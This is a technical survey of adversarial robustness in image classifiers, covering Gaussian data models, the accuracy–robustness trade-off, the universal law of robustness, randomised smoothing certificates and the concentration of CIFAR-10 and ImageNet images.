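MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so the Bernoulli model should describe them better than the Gaussian one. Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to a network for MNIST and found that the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Even without adversarial training, the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known against perturbations of up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to binary, the layer made no significant difference.

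The paper's other experiments agree with the general claim that robustness takes more data. An adversarially trained network classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under attack. On test images, it had 87% ordinary accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These experiments don't test the √d rate. Testing it would require changing the number of dimensions while keeping the task the same.

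Schmidt and colleagues suggest two reasons the bound might not apply to image classifiers. The noise within real classes may be much smaller than in the model. A learning method may also build in useful assumptions about images, whereas the proof averages over every possible θ.

### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

In the Gaussian model with moderate budgets, a robust classifier exists and can be learned with enough data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which even unlimited data would not help. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, which are independent given the label, each normal with mean ηy and variance 1.

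Let η = 3/√d, which is about 0.054 when d = 3,072. The average of the weak features has mean 3y/√d and standard deviation 1/√d, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or about 0.11, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the sign of the average then matches the label only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, even under attack, as long as the budget is below 1.

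No classifier can have both high accuracy and high robustness on this task. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, so the classifier must get at least four fifths of these right by following the weak features instead. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is correct and reverse its weak features. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier will assign at least four fifths of such inputs to that other class. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is correct with probability p, a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). On this task, the limit is 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy.

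The limit disappears if the strong feature is always correct. The construction also depends heavily on the weak features being independent. If every pair had a correlation of just 0.1 within each class, their average would match the label only 57% of the time in 3,072 dimensions, and an accurate classifier would have little reason to use them. The classes must also overlap once every input may move by ε, which researchers can check by measuring distances between pictures of different classes.

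Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Using more of the weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Later work calls such predictive but fragile patterns non-robust features. Adversarial training also improved a network's accuracy on unperturbed digits when the training set was small, but reduced that accuracy when the network was trained on all of MNIST's training data.

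### Exact results for adversarial training

For linear classifiers and Gaussian classes, both kinds of accuracy have simple formulas. Let the class means be μ and −μ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class. A classifier that takes the sign of w·x has

accuracy = Φ(w·μ/s)

robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖\*)/s)

where s = √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the score. The quantity ‖w‖\* is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. For an ℓ2 attacker it is the Euclidean length of w, and for an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. The hard part is predicting which w training will produce.

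Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, solved this problem in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. Although w is random, the few quantities in the formulas converge to fixed values. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate these values by solving an optimisation problem in a handful of variables. Simulations with only 400 dimensions matched the predictions closely.

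In the isotropic examples, adversarial training can raise, lower or leave unchanged ordinary accuracy, depending on the attack norm and the amount of data. When n/d is below a certain threshold, some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks then leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, while training against ℓ∞ attacks lowers it. Above the threshold, ℓ2 training raises ordinary accuracy, while ℓ∞ training first raises it and then lowers it as the allowed perturbation grows.

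Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the best possible robust classifiers without considering how to train them. For two equally common isotropic classes and an ℓ2 attacker, the boundary that minimises ordinary risk also minimises adversarial risk, so there is no trade-off. There is always a trade-off if one class is more common. For example, if the means are at −2 and +2 on a line, σ = 1, and 90% of inputs belong to the class at −2, the most accurate boundary is at 0.55. Against an attacker who can move each input by up to 1, the most robust boundary is at 1.10. Moving the boundary from 0.55 to 1.10 lowers adversarial risk from 8.7% to 7.0% and raises ordinary risk from 1.2% to 1.9%.

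With three classes whose means lie in a row, the best robust classifier may never assign any input to the middle one. For ℓ∞ attacks on two equally common isotropic classes, the best linear classifier shrinks every coordinate of the mean towards zero by ε and gives no weight to coordinates whose magnitude is below ε. This matches the result of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a robust classifier must not use the weak features.

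Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues modeled this in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) by dividing the coordinates of Gaussian inputs into blocks that can differ in variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. They derived exact formulas for the errors of adversarially trained linear classifiers in the same kind of limit.

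With only one type of feature, adversarial training brings no lasting benefit, because its effect on both kinds of error shrinks in proportion to d/n as data become abundant. With two types, the effect can persist. If training protects the fragile features more, fewer inputs lie within reach of the boundary but ordinary error rises, and at small enough budgets the overall effect is an improvement. Training can also neutralise attacks along directions unrelated to the label without reducing accuracy.

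Tanner and colleagues report a similar general pattern on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. On simulated Gaussian data with 1,000 dimensions, their formulas predicted the actual errors.

Researchers have since extended the exact approach to other settings. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes both how a classifier changes during adversarial training on two Gaussian classes and where it ends up. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) covers a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. It proves that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, although in other cases there is no reduction.

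### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound that applies to almost any kind of model, including deep networks. It concerns the model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. A small L guarantees robustness, because a change of length ε then moves the output by at most Lε. Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow. Then, up to logarithms,

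L ≥ constant × √(nd/p).

Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, but a model of that size must have an L at least on the order of √d. To keep L constant as the problem grows, the model needs about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that this partly explains why networks in practice have so many parameters.

The law assumes that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not astronomically large, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry or are a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that, for some fixed c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

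P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for all t ≥ 0,

where E f is the average of f over the data. This is concentration of measure at a rate set by the dimension. It holds for a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate and for the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. Because the law allows mixtures, gaps between classes do not rule it out.

The proof starts with a single function f, with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn. The labels are random, +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, f cannot equal +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another, so for at least one of the two labels, the probability that f gives that label to a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the training examples have that label, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with p parameters can represent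 roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. One of these is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST by Madry and colleagues, and called the comparison "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with d = 784 the law would require about 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke instead assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. This gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, which overlaps the experimental range.

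For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. From this they calculated that a network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They cite one estimate of about 40, which with 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size that those networks had already reached. That estimate may be too low for this purpose, since Bubeck and Sellke also point out that data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.

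They acknowledge other mismatches. The law concerns ℓ2 changes and the fit to training data, but the experiments measured accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. It is also unclear what counts as label noise in a collection of clearly written digits.

The law of robustness is weaker under weaker assumptions about the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry premise and obtained a bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data, without the factor √d. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied an intermediate case. Inputs with independent Laplace coordinates have heavier tails than Gaussian inputs and do not satisfy isoperimetry for any c, but they satisfy a weaker condition, under which the probability of a deviation t falls exponentially in t instead of t².

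Peter proved that this condition is enough for the full law if the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. For much larger models the bound drops to about n√d/p, and Peter constructed Laplace examples in which the full law fails for extremely large models. The 61n limit excludes the most interesting case, a model with nd parameters, whenever d is more than about 61. The weaker bound does not rule out a smooth fit with about n√d parameters. For MNIST with all 784 pixels, that is 1.7 million parameters, compared with 47 million under the full law, ignoring constants and logarithms.

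The law also doesn't guarantee that a large model will be robust. Peter cites results by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer of a random network. In their setting, these models stay fragile at any size.

### Gaussian stand-ins for real data

There are nevertheless good reasons to think that Gaussian results carry over to real data for some quantities. A linear classifier's decision depends only on a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's many coordinates. Such sums are often close to normal even when the coordinates are not. If the score is close to normal within each class, its mean and variance in each class determine the error rate. Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances would then give the same error as the real data. Researchers call this Gaussian universality or Gaussian equivalence.

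Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, examined when a single Gaussian can stand in for a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They derived the training and test errors of generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, in the high-dimensional limit. Whether a single Gaussian gives the same errors as the mixture depends on how the weights that generate the labels align with the clusters' means and covariances. Training error can be easier to predict, because it follows a simple formula for least-squares models that fit every training label exactly.

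A mixture of Gaussians can approximate more kinds of data than a single Gaussian can. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) reports that mixtures give correct predictions in many settings, including for data passed through random features and for pictures made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator. Dobriban and colleagues also cite work on GAN pictures in defence of their Gaussian model. But a GAN makes its pictures from random numbers, often Gaussian ones, so success on GAN pictures is only indirect evidence about photographs.

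MNIST is a direct counterexample. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) compares the raw pixels of the digits with Gaussian data that have the same mean and covariance. The scores on the real digits were clearly not normally distributed, and a prediction that assumed normal scores did not match the measured performance. Training on the Gaussian data also gave substantially different performance from training on the digits.

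Universality can also hold for one quantity and fail for another on the same data. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) explains why it holds more reliably for training error than for test error. If many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, a small change in the data can move the best weights a long way while barely changing the training error. The test error may then change a great deal. Robust accuracy also depends on the weights through ‖w‖\*, so it could change for the same reason.

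How far a network departs from Gaussian predictions may also depend on how long it has trained. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) report in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks learn simple statistics first, such as means and covariances, and higher-order ones later. Belrose and colleagues (2024) support this view in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. If this is right, a Gaussian model describes a network better early in training than at the end, but most research on adversarial examples uses fully trained networks.

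Work on adversarial risk has often started from universality. For example, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) cites results by Goldt and colleagues, among others, to motivate studying attacks on Gaussian data. This is reasonable for linear classifiers, provided that training on the Gaussian data gives similar weights to training on the original data. An attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖\* regardless of the input distribution, so Gaussian data that reproduces the distribution of scores also reproduces the robust accuracy.

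Non-linear classifiers can use properties of the data that means and covariances do not capture, as thresholding does in the Bernoulli model. A Gaussian replacement with the same means and covariances can therefore predict ordinary accuracy well but still badly underestimate robust accuracy.

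## Gaussian noise and Gaussian weights in place of Gaussian data

Results about added Gaussian noise or random Gaussian weights avoid the problem of assuming that data are Gaussian, because their own Gaussian assumption holds exactly. As before, n is the number of coordinates in an input.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether a network's mistakes on noisy pictures predict how close its adversarial examples are. They added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of a picture x₀. The error rate μ is the share of noisy copies for which the network's answer differs from the label of x₀.

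Suppose the network's boundary is flat and lies at distance D from x₀. The noise moves the picture towards the boundary by a normal amount with standard deviation σ, so it carries the picture across with probability Φ(−D/σ). Setting this equal to μ gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With an error rate μ of 1% under noise of σ = 0.1, the distance D to the nearest error is 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy lies 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, it lies 5.54 away, 24 times as far as that error. If the boundary is flat, a few mistakes under heavy noise therefore imply that a very small adversarial change can also cause a mistake.

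Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies. They used a multi-step attack to search for the error nearest to the clean picture, up to a distance of 1. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy pictures, plus an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. Most pictures lay close to the line the formula predicts.

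The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line, with errors farther from the clean pictures than its performance in noise predicted. Training on noise and adversarial training each increased both noise tolerance and the distance to errors on average, but training on noise had the larger effect on tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the pattern at all, because it had become more robust to small perturbations but no better in noise. The formula therefore describes many trained networks, though training can produce exceptions.

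Individual images can also depart from the formula. When Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to target any label found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. Like robust accuracy, the measured distances are only upper limits.

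### Noisy pictures and clean pictures

The noisy copies follow an isotropic Gaussian centred on x₀, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them exactly. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for every network and every photograph.

Ford and colleagues estimated this median distance from 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture. For all five networks, it was already close to the largest value the inequality allows. A network can therefore become much more robust on noisy pictures only by misclassifying fewer of them, which is difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

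The inequality gives −σΦ⁻¹(μ) as an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error, while the flat-boundary formula gives it as the distance from the clean picture x₀. The inequality does not constrain the distance from x₀, because x₀ sits at the centre of the noise, where there are practically no noisy copies. Suppose that σ = 0.1 and a network is wrong on exactly those points that are more than 5.71 from x₀. It misclassifies about 1% of the noisy copies, and half of all noisy copies lie within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires. The clean picture, however, is 5.71 from the nearest error. A tiny region of errors right beside x₀ would instead give the clean picture an adversarial example and leave μ practically unchanged. The link between noise and adversarial examples of clean pictures is therefore empirical.

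### Large random changes that do no harm

A second set of experiments seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network for each. Their attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test pictures. For each vulnerable picture, they then tried 2,000 random changes, each no larger than a chosen multiple of the size of the smallest adversarial change they had found.

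| Largest random change, relative to the adversarial one | Vulnerable CIFAR-10 test pictures that at least one of 2,000 random changes fooled |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, changes up to ten times as long fooled one standard network on 2.5% of vulnerable pictures and another on 1.4%.

These results are consistent with those of Ford and colleagues, who used much longer noise. In 3,072 dimensions, noise must be 24 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary to cause 1% errors. If the noise is only ten times as long as that distance, the boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away, and a random change crosses it about once in 66 million tries. For ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 coordinates, noise must be 167 times as long as the distance to cause 1% errors.

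Ford and colleagues fix the noise in each coordinate, so its total length grows like √n and the error rate at a given distance from the boundary stays the same. Sutton and colleagues instead fix the total length, so the part of the noise that points towards the boundary shrinks as n grows. They prove that the chance of crossing a nearby flat boundary then falls exponentially with n, and conclude that random testing is a very inefficient way to look for adversarial examples.

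The CIFAR-10 networks were more sensitive to random changes than they would be if their decision boundaries were flat. With flat boundaries, 2,000 random tries at ten times the adversarial distance would find an error for about one picture in 30,000, but they found one for 41% of pictures. The boundaries may curve towards the pictures, or the attack may have missed closer errors. Errors at around 60% of the recorded distances would be enough to explain the 41%.

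The papers differ on whether training with noise helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and that it greatly lowered accuracy. The results may differ partly because the papers measured different things, since training can move errors farther from the pictures and still leave most pictures vulnerable to attack.

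### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also turn a fragile classifier into a provably robust one, through a method called randomised smoothing. The method replaces any classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which gives an input x the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

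Suppose f gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p greater than one half. An attacker who adds δ to x moves the centre of the noise to x + δ. The output of g stays the same as long as f still gives label A to more than half of the noisy copies around x + δ.

All that is known about f is that the region where it answers A has probability p under the original noise. The worst case is the region of this kind that has the lowest probability under the shifted noise. To construct it, start with the points where the shifted density is smallest relative to the original density, and keep adding points in that order until the region has probability p. This ratio of densities depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. The worst region is therefore a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. (Statisticians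 know this argument from the Neyman–Pearson lemma on hypothesis tests.)

Moving the centre towards that boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, lowers the probability of A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

No change with ℓ2 norm less than R can alter g's answer. If we know that the second most common label has probability at most q, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone do not guarantee any larger radius.

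With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, R is 0.23, the same as in Ford and colleagues' example. The half-space is the extreme case in both calculations. The value 0.23 is guaranteed for g but is only a prediction for the original classifier f, and it can be wrong if f's boundaries are curved.

The proof needs no assumption about the data because x is fixed and the noise is the only random quantity. It applies to a photograph, a recording or a list of arbitrary numbers. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, it doesn't depend on the design of f either. The data do affect whether g gives the right answer and whether p is high enough for a useful radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when f is trained only on clean images, because its answers then vary too much under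 noise.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from many noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence limit. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 copies of each, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The number of copies also limits the radius R. If all 10,000 copies of a picture receive the same label, the lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, so R cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Doubling that radius at the same σ would take about 90 billion copies.

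Sutton and colleagues criticise methods of this kind, arguing that in high dimensions it takes exponentially many samples of random noise to find an adversarial example. This is a fair objection to using noise to test f. Certifying g does not require finding an adversarial example of f, although the number of samples needed does grow exponentially once R is several times σ.

Increasing σ gives larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) show this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* with one CIFAR-10 classifier and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. At σ = 0.25, it classifies 87% of pictures correctly but certifies none at radius 1. Raising σ to 1 reduces accuracy to 48%, but 19% of pictures then have a certificate at radius 1. They therefore choose a noise level for each picture. The guarantee still holds if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified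 radius, and they use a second smoothed classifier to establish that it does.

### Certified accuracy on real photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated value. Unlike robust accuracy under a set of attacks, it cannot fall when someone invents a better attack. Two recent methods also report high certified accuracy on ImageNet. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network to give consistent answers as the noise in a picture increases. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and train the classifier on cases where the denoising goes badly wrong.

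| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues use one system for every radius, while the other rows show results for the best noise level at each radius. Lei and colleagues tested 500 pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100, so sampling error alone could shift their figures by nearly ten percentage points.

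These figures are evidence about photographs as well as classifiers. If more than half of ImageNet pictures have a correct certificate at radius 1.0, no theorem can show that every classifier must be vulnerable to changes of that length on most such pictures.

If CIFAR-10 pictures followed an isotropic Gaussian with σ = 0.25, as in the earlier example, the isoperimetric inequality would imply that at most about 5% of them could keep their label under every change of length 0.5. This limit holds for any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 CIFAR-10 test pictures as correctly classified at that radius, so the isotropic model fails at the scale that matters for the theorem.

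The certified changes are still small. A change of ℓ2 length 1.0, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, alters each number by 0.0026, less than one step of an 8-bit file. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of ℓ2 length up to 12.2 in a picture of this size. Certificates up to radius 2 therefore do not establish whether a classifier can withstand larger ℓ∞ attacks.

### Networks with random weights

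Training usually starts from random weights, so theorems about Gaussian weights describe networks before training.

The simplest case is a linear classifier that labels x by the sign of w·x, where w is a random Gaussian vector. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. Because w points in a random direction, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n, where n is the dimension of x, so the boundary is about ‖x‖/√n away. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has n = 3,072 pixel values, this distance is about 1.8% of ‖x‖.

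*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves a similar result for networks of any fixed depth. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If any nonzero input x is fixed before the weights are drawn at random, then with high probability a single step along the gradient of the output, of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√n, reverses the output's sign. The constant grows with depth, and the result requires that no layer be too narrow compared with the widest one.

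The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the network behaves almost like a random linear function there. This also explains why the attack is easy to find, which most of the concentration theorems do not explain.

The depth limit is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that random networks with suitable widths and at least n³ layers usually give almost the same output for every input of a given length. Such a network has no adversarial examples because its answer never changes, which also makes it useless as a classifier.

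The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues excludes networks whose width grows exponentially with n. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed this limit and allowed many kinds of unit besides ReLU. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, instead of throughout a ball. This is still difficult to prove, because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. But in a two-layer network with first-layer weights W, the units' responses to x depend on W only through Wx. Once Wx is fixed, the rest of W is still random and Gaussian, so Montanari and Wu could calculate how the output changes along the gradient.

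Both theorems assume that the weights are independent Gaussian draws, which is no longer true after training. Trained weights also depend on pictures that resemble the ones the network will later see. Training changes the meaning of an attack too, because an untrained network has learned no correct labels. A perturbed input that reverses its output is therefore an adversarial example only under the prediction-change definition.

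Trained networks can be much more fragile than the random linear function. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Fawzi and colleagues attacked needed a change only about a ninetieth as large as the random linear function did, relative to the length of a picture. Random weights alone do not explain that much fragility.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear around their inputs. Measurements by Ford and colleagues suggest that many do for small perturbations, with adversarially trained networks as the main exceptions. A nearly linear network is still robust if its gradient is small compared with its output, and Bartlett and colleagues cite a training method that improves robustness while keeping the network nearly linear.

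Montanari and Wu cite one theorem about trained networks with two layers of weights. It shows that these networks are fragile if they classify every training example correctly at the end of training and the number of examples is at most of order √n. For CIFAR-10 images, √n is about 55, but the dataset has 50,000 training images.

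## Correlated pixels and the measured concentration of image datasets

If images followed an isotropic Gaussian distribution, every pixel would vary by the same amount and no two pixels would be correlated. In real photographs, pixels do vary by roughly the same amount, but many are strongly correlated, so the concentration theorems imply much less about small ℓ2 changes.

### The power-law spectrum

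Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, checked both conditions on STL10, a varied collection of photographs, after converting them to greyscale at 96 × 96 pixels. The mean and standard deviation of the brightness were nearly the same at every pixel. But nearby pixels tended to be bright or dark together, because photographs contain large areas of similar brightness, such as sky. This correlation weakened with distance but hardly depended on the direction from one pixel to the other or on where the pair was in the picture.

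The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, which are striped patterns that differ in direction and in the number of stripes, k, that fit across the picture. Waves with a small k describe gradual changes in brightness, and waves with a large k describe fine detail. In STL10, the strengths of different waves were almost uncorrelated. The waves are therefore close to the principal directions of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary without correlation.

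The variance of a wave's strength fell roughly as 1/k³. Randono left the horizontal and vertical waves out of this fit. They are unusually strong, mainly because opposite edges of a photograph do not match.

This kind of relation is called a power law. Doubling k divides the variance by eight, whether the stripes are broad or narrow. Randono dates the discovery to 1987, citing David Field among others, and lists Ruderman and Bialek among those who followed it up. Field's estimate of the variance was closer to 1/k². Ruderman later explained the power law by treating pictures as collages of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law.

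Pixels can all have the same variance even when directions in pixel space have very different variances, because each wave spreads over the whole picture. A 32 × 32 greyscale picture has 1,023 waves, not counting its overall brightness. If a wave's variance falls with its spatial frequency k as 1/k³, the 28 longest waves hold about 80% of the total variance. If it falls as 1/k², they hold about 46%. In an isotropic Gaussian, they would hold 2.7%.

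### A bound for correlated Gaussians

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to correlated coordinates. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data, and let Σ^(1/2) be its square root, the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. If a set E has probability α, then

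P(E(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ).

The bound holds for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞. It replaces the σ of the isotropic formula with ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ, the largest factor by which multiplying by Σ^(1/2) can increase a vector's ℓp norm.

The bound follows from the isotropic case by a change of variables. Any Gaussian input can be written as x = θ + Σ^(1/2)z, where θ is the mean and z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Moving z by an ℓ2 distance t moves x by an ℓp distance of at most t‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ, because a vector's ℓp length is never greater than its ℓ2 length when p is at least 2. So any z within ℓ2 distance ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ of a value that corresponds to a point in E gives an x within ε of E. The isotropic inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of these values of z.

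For ℓ2, ‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ is the standard deviation along the direction of largest variance. No better bound is possible, because a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction grows exactly as slowly as the formula allows. Errors can therefore be much farther from most of the data when the data vary widely in even one direction.

### A CIFAR-10 example

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how much this matters. One experiment by Mahloujifar and colleagues used an error region containing 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images and an ℓ2 budget of 0.4905. CIFAR-10 colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the variances of the 3,072 values in each image add up to about 192.

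Suppose first that this variance is the same in every direction, as in an isotropic Gaussian. The standard deviation is then 0.25 in each, and since Φ⁻¹(0.0514) = −1.63, the adversarial risk is at least

Φ(−1.63 + 0.4905/0.25) = 63%.

In fact, the leading principal direction of CIFAR-10 holds roughly 29% of the variance. Its standard deviation is √(0.29 × 192), or about 7.5, which is 30 times as large. For a Gaussian with this property, the lowest possible adversarial risk is

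Φ(−1.63 + 0.4905/7.5) = 5.9%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured 5.83% for their region.

The 29% does not need to be accurate. If the leading direction held only 10% of the variance, the result would be 6.4%. Measurements on real pictures also support a standard deviation of this size. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested a half-space chosen by the method of Gilmer and colleagues. It contained 5.27% of the pictures, and 5.93% were either in it or within 0.4905 of it. For a half-space in Gaussian data, the share would grow by this amount if the standard deviation in the direction perpendicular to its boundary were about 8.4.

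The measurement rules out the isotropic model, as the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 did. But the close match between 5.9% and 5.83% is not evidence that pictures are Gaussian, because many distributions that spread widely in some direction would give a figure just above 5.14%.

The theorem also guarantees little for the correlated Gaussian. The budget would have to be about 24 for 95% of pictures to be within reach of every region of this size, but a typical picture is only about 14 from the average picture.

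Correlation matters less for ℓ∞, because a threshold on a single coordinate already gives a robust error region in the isotropic model. With σ = 0.25, such a region containing 5.22% of the probability grows to only 6.7% when expanded by the usual budget of 8/255. The isotropic model therefore does not imply that CIFAR-10 classifiers are fragile at that budget, although it does at ordinary ℓ2 budgets.

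### Estimating concentration from samples

Real images may not follow any Gaussian distribution, so it is better to estimate the concentration function h(α, ε) without assuming one. This is difficult because the true distribution is unknown and h is a minimum over all possible sets, which no search can cover.

Mahloujifar and colleagues counted images instead of calculating probabilities. They searched a limited family of sets for one that contained at least a share α of the training images and had as few others as possible within ε of it. They then repeated the count on test images not used in the search.

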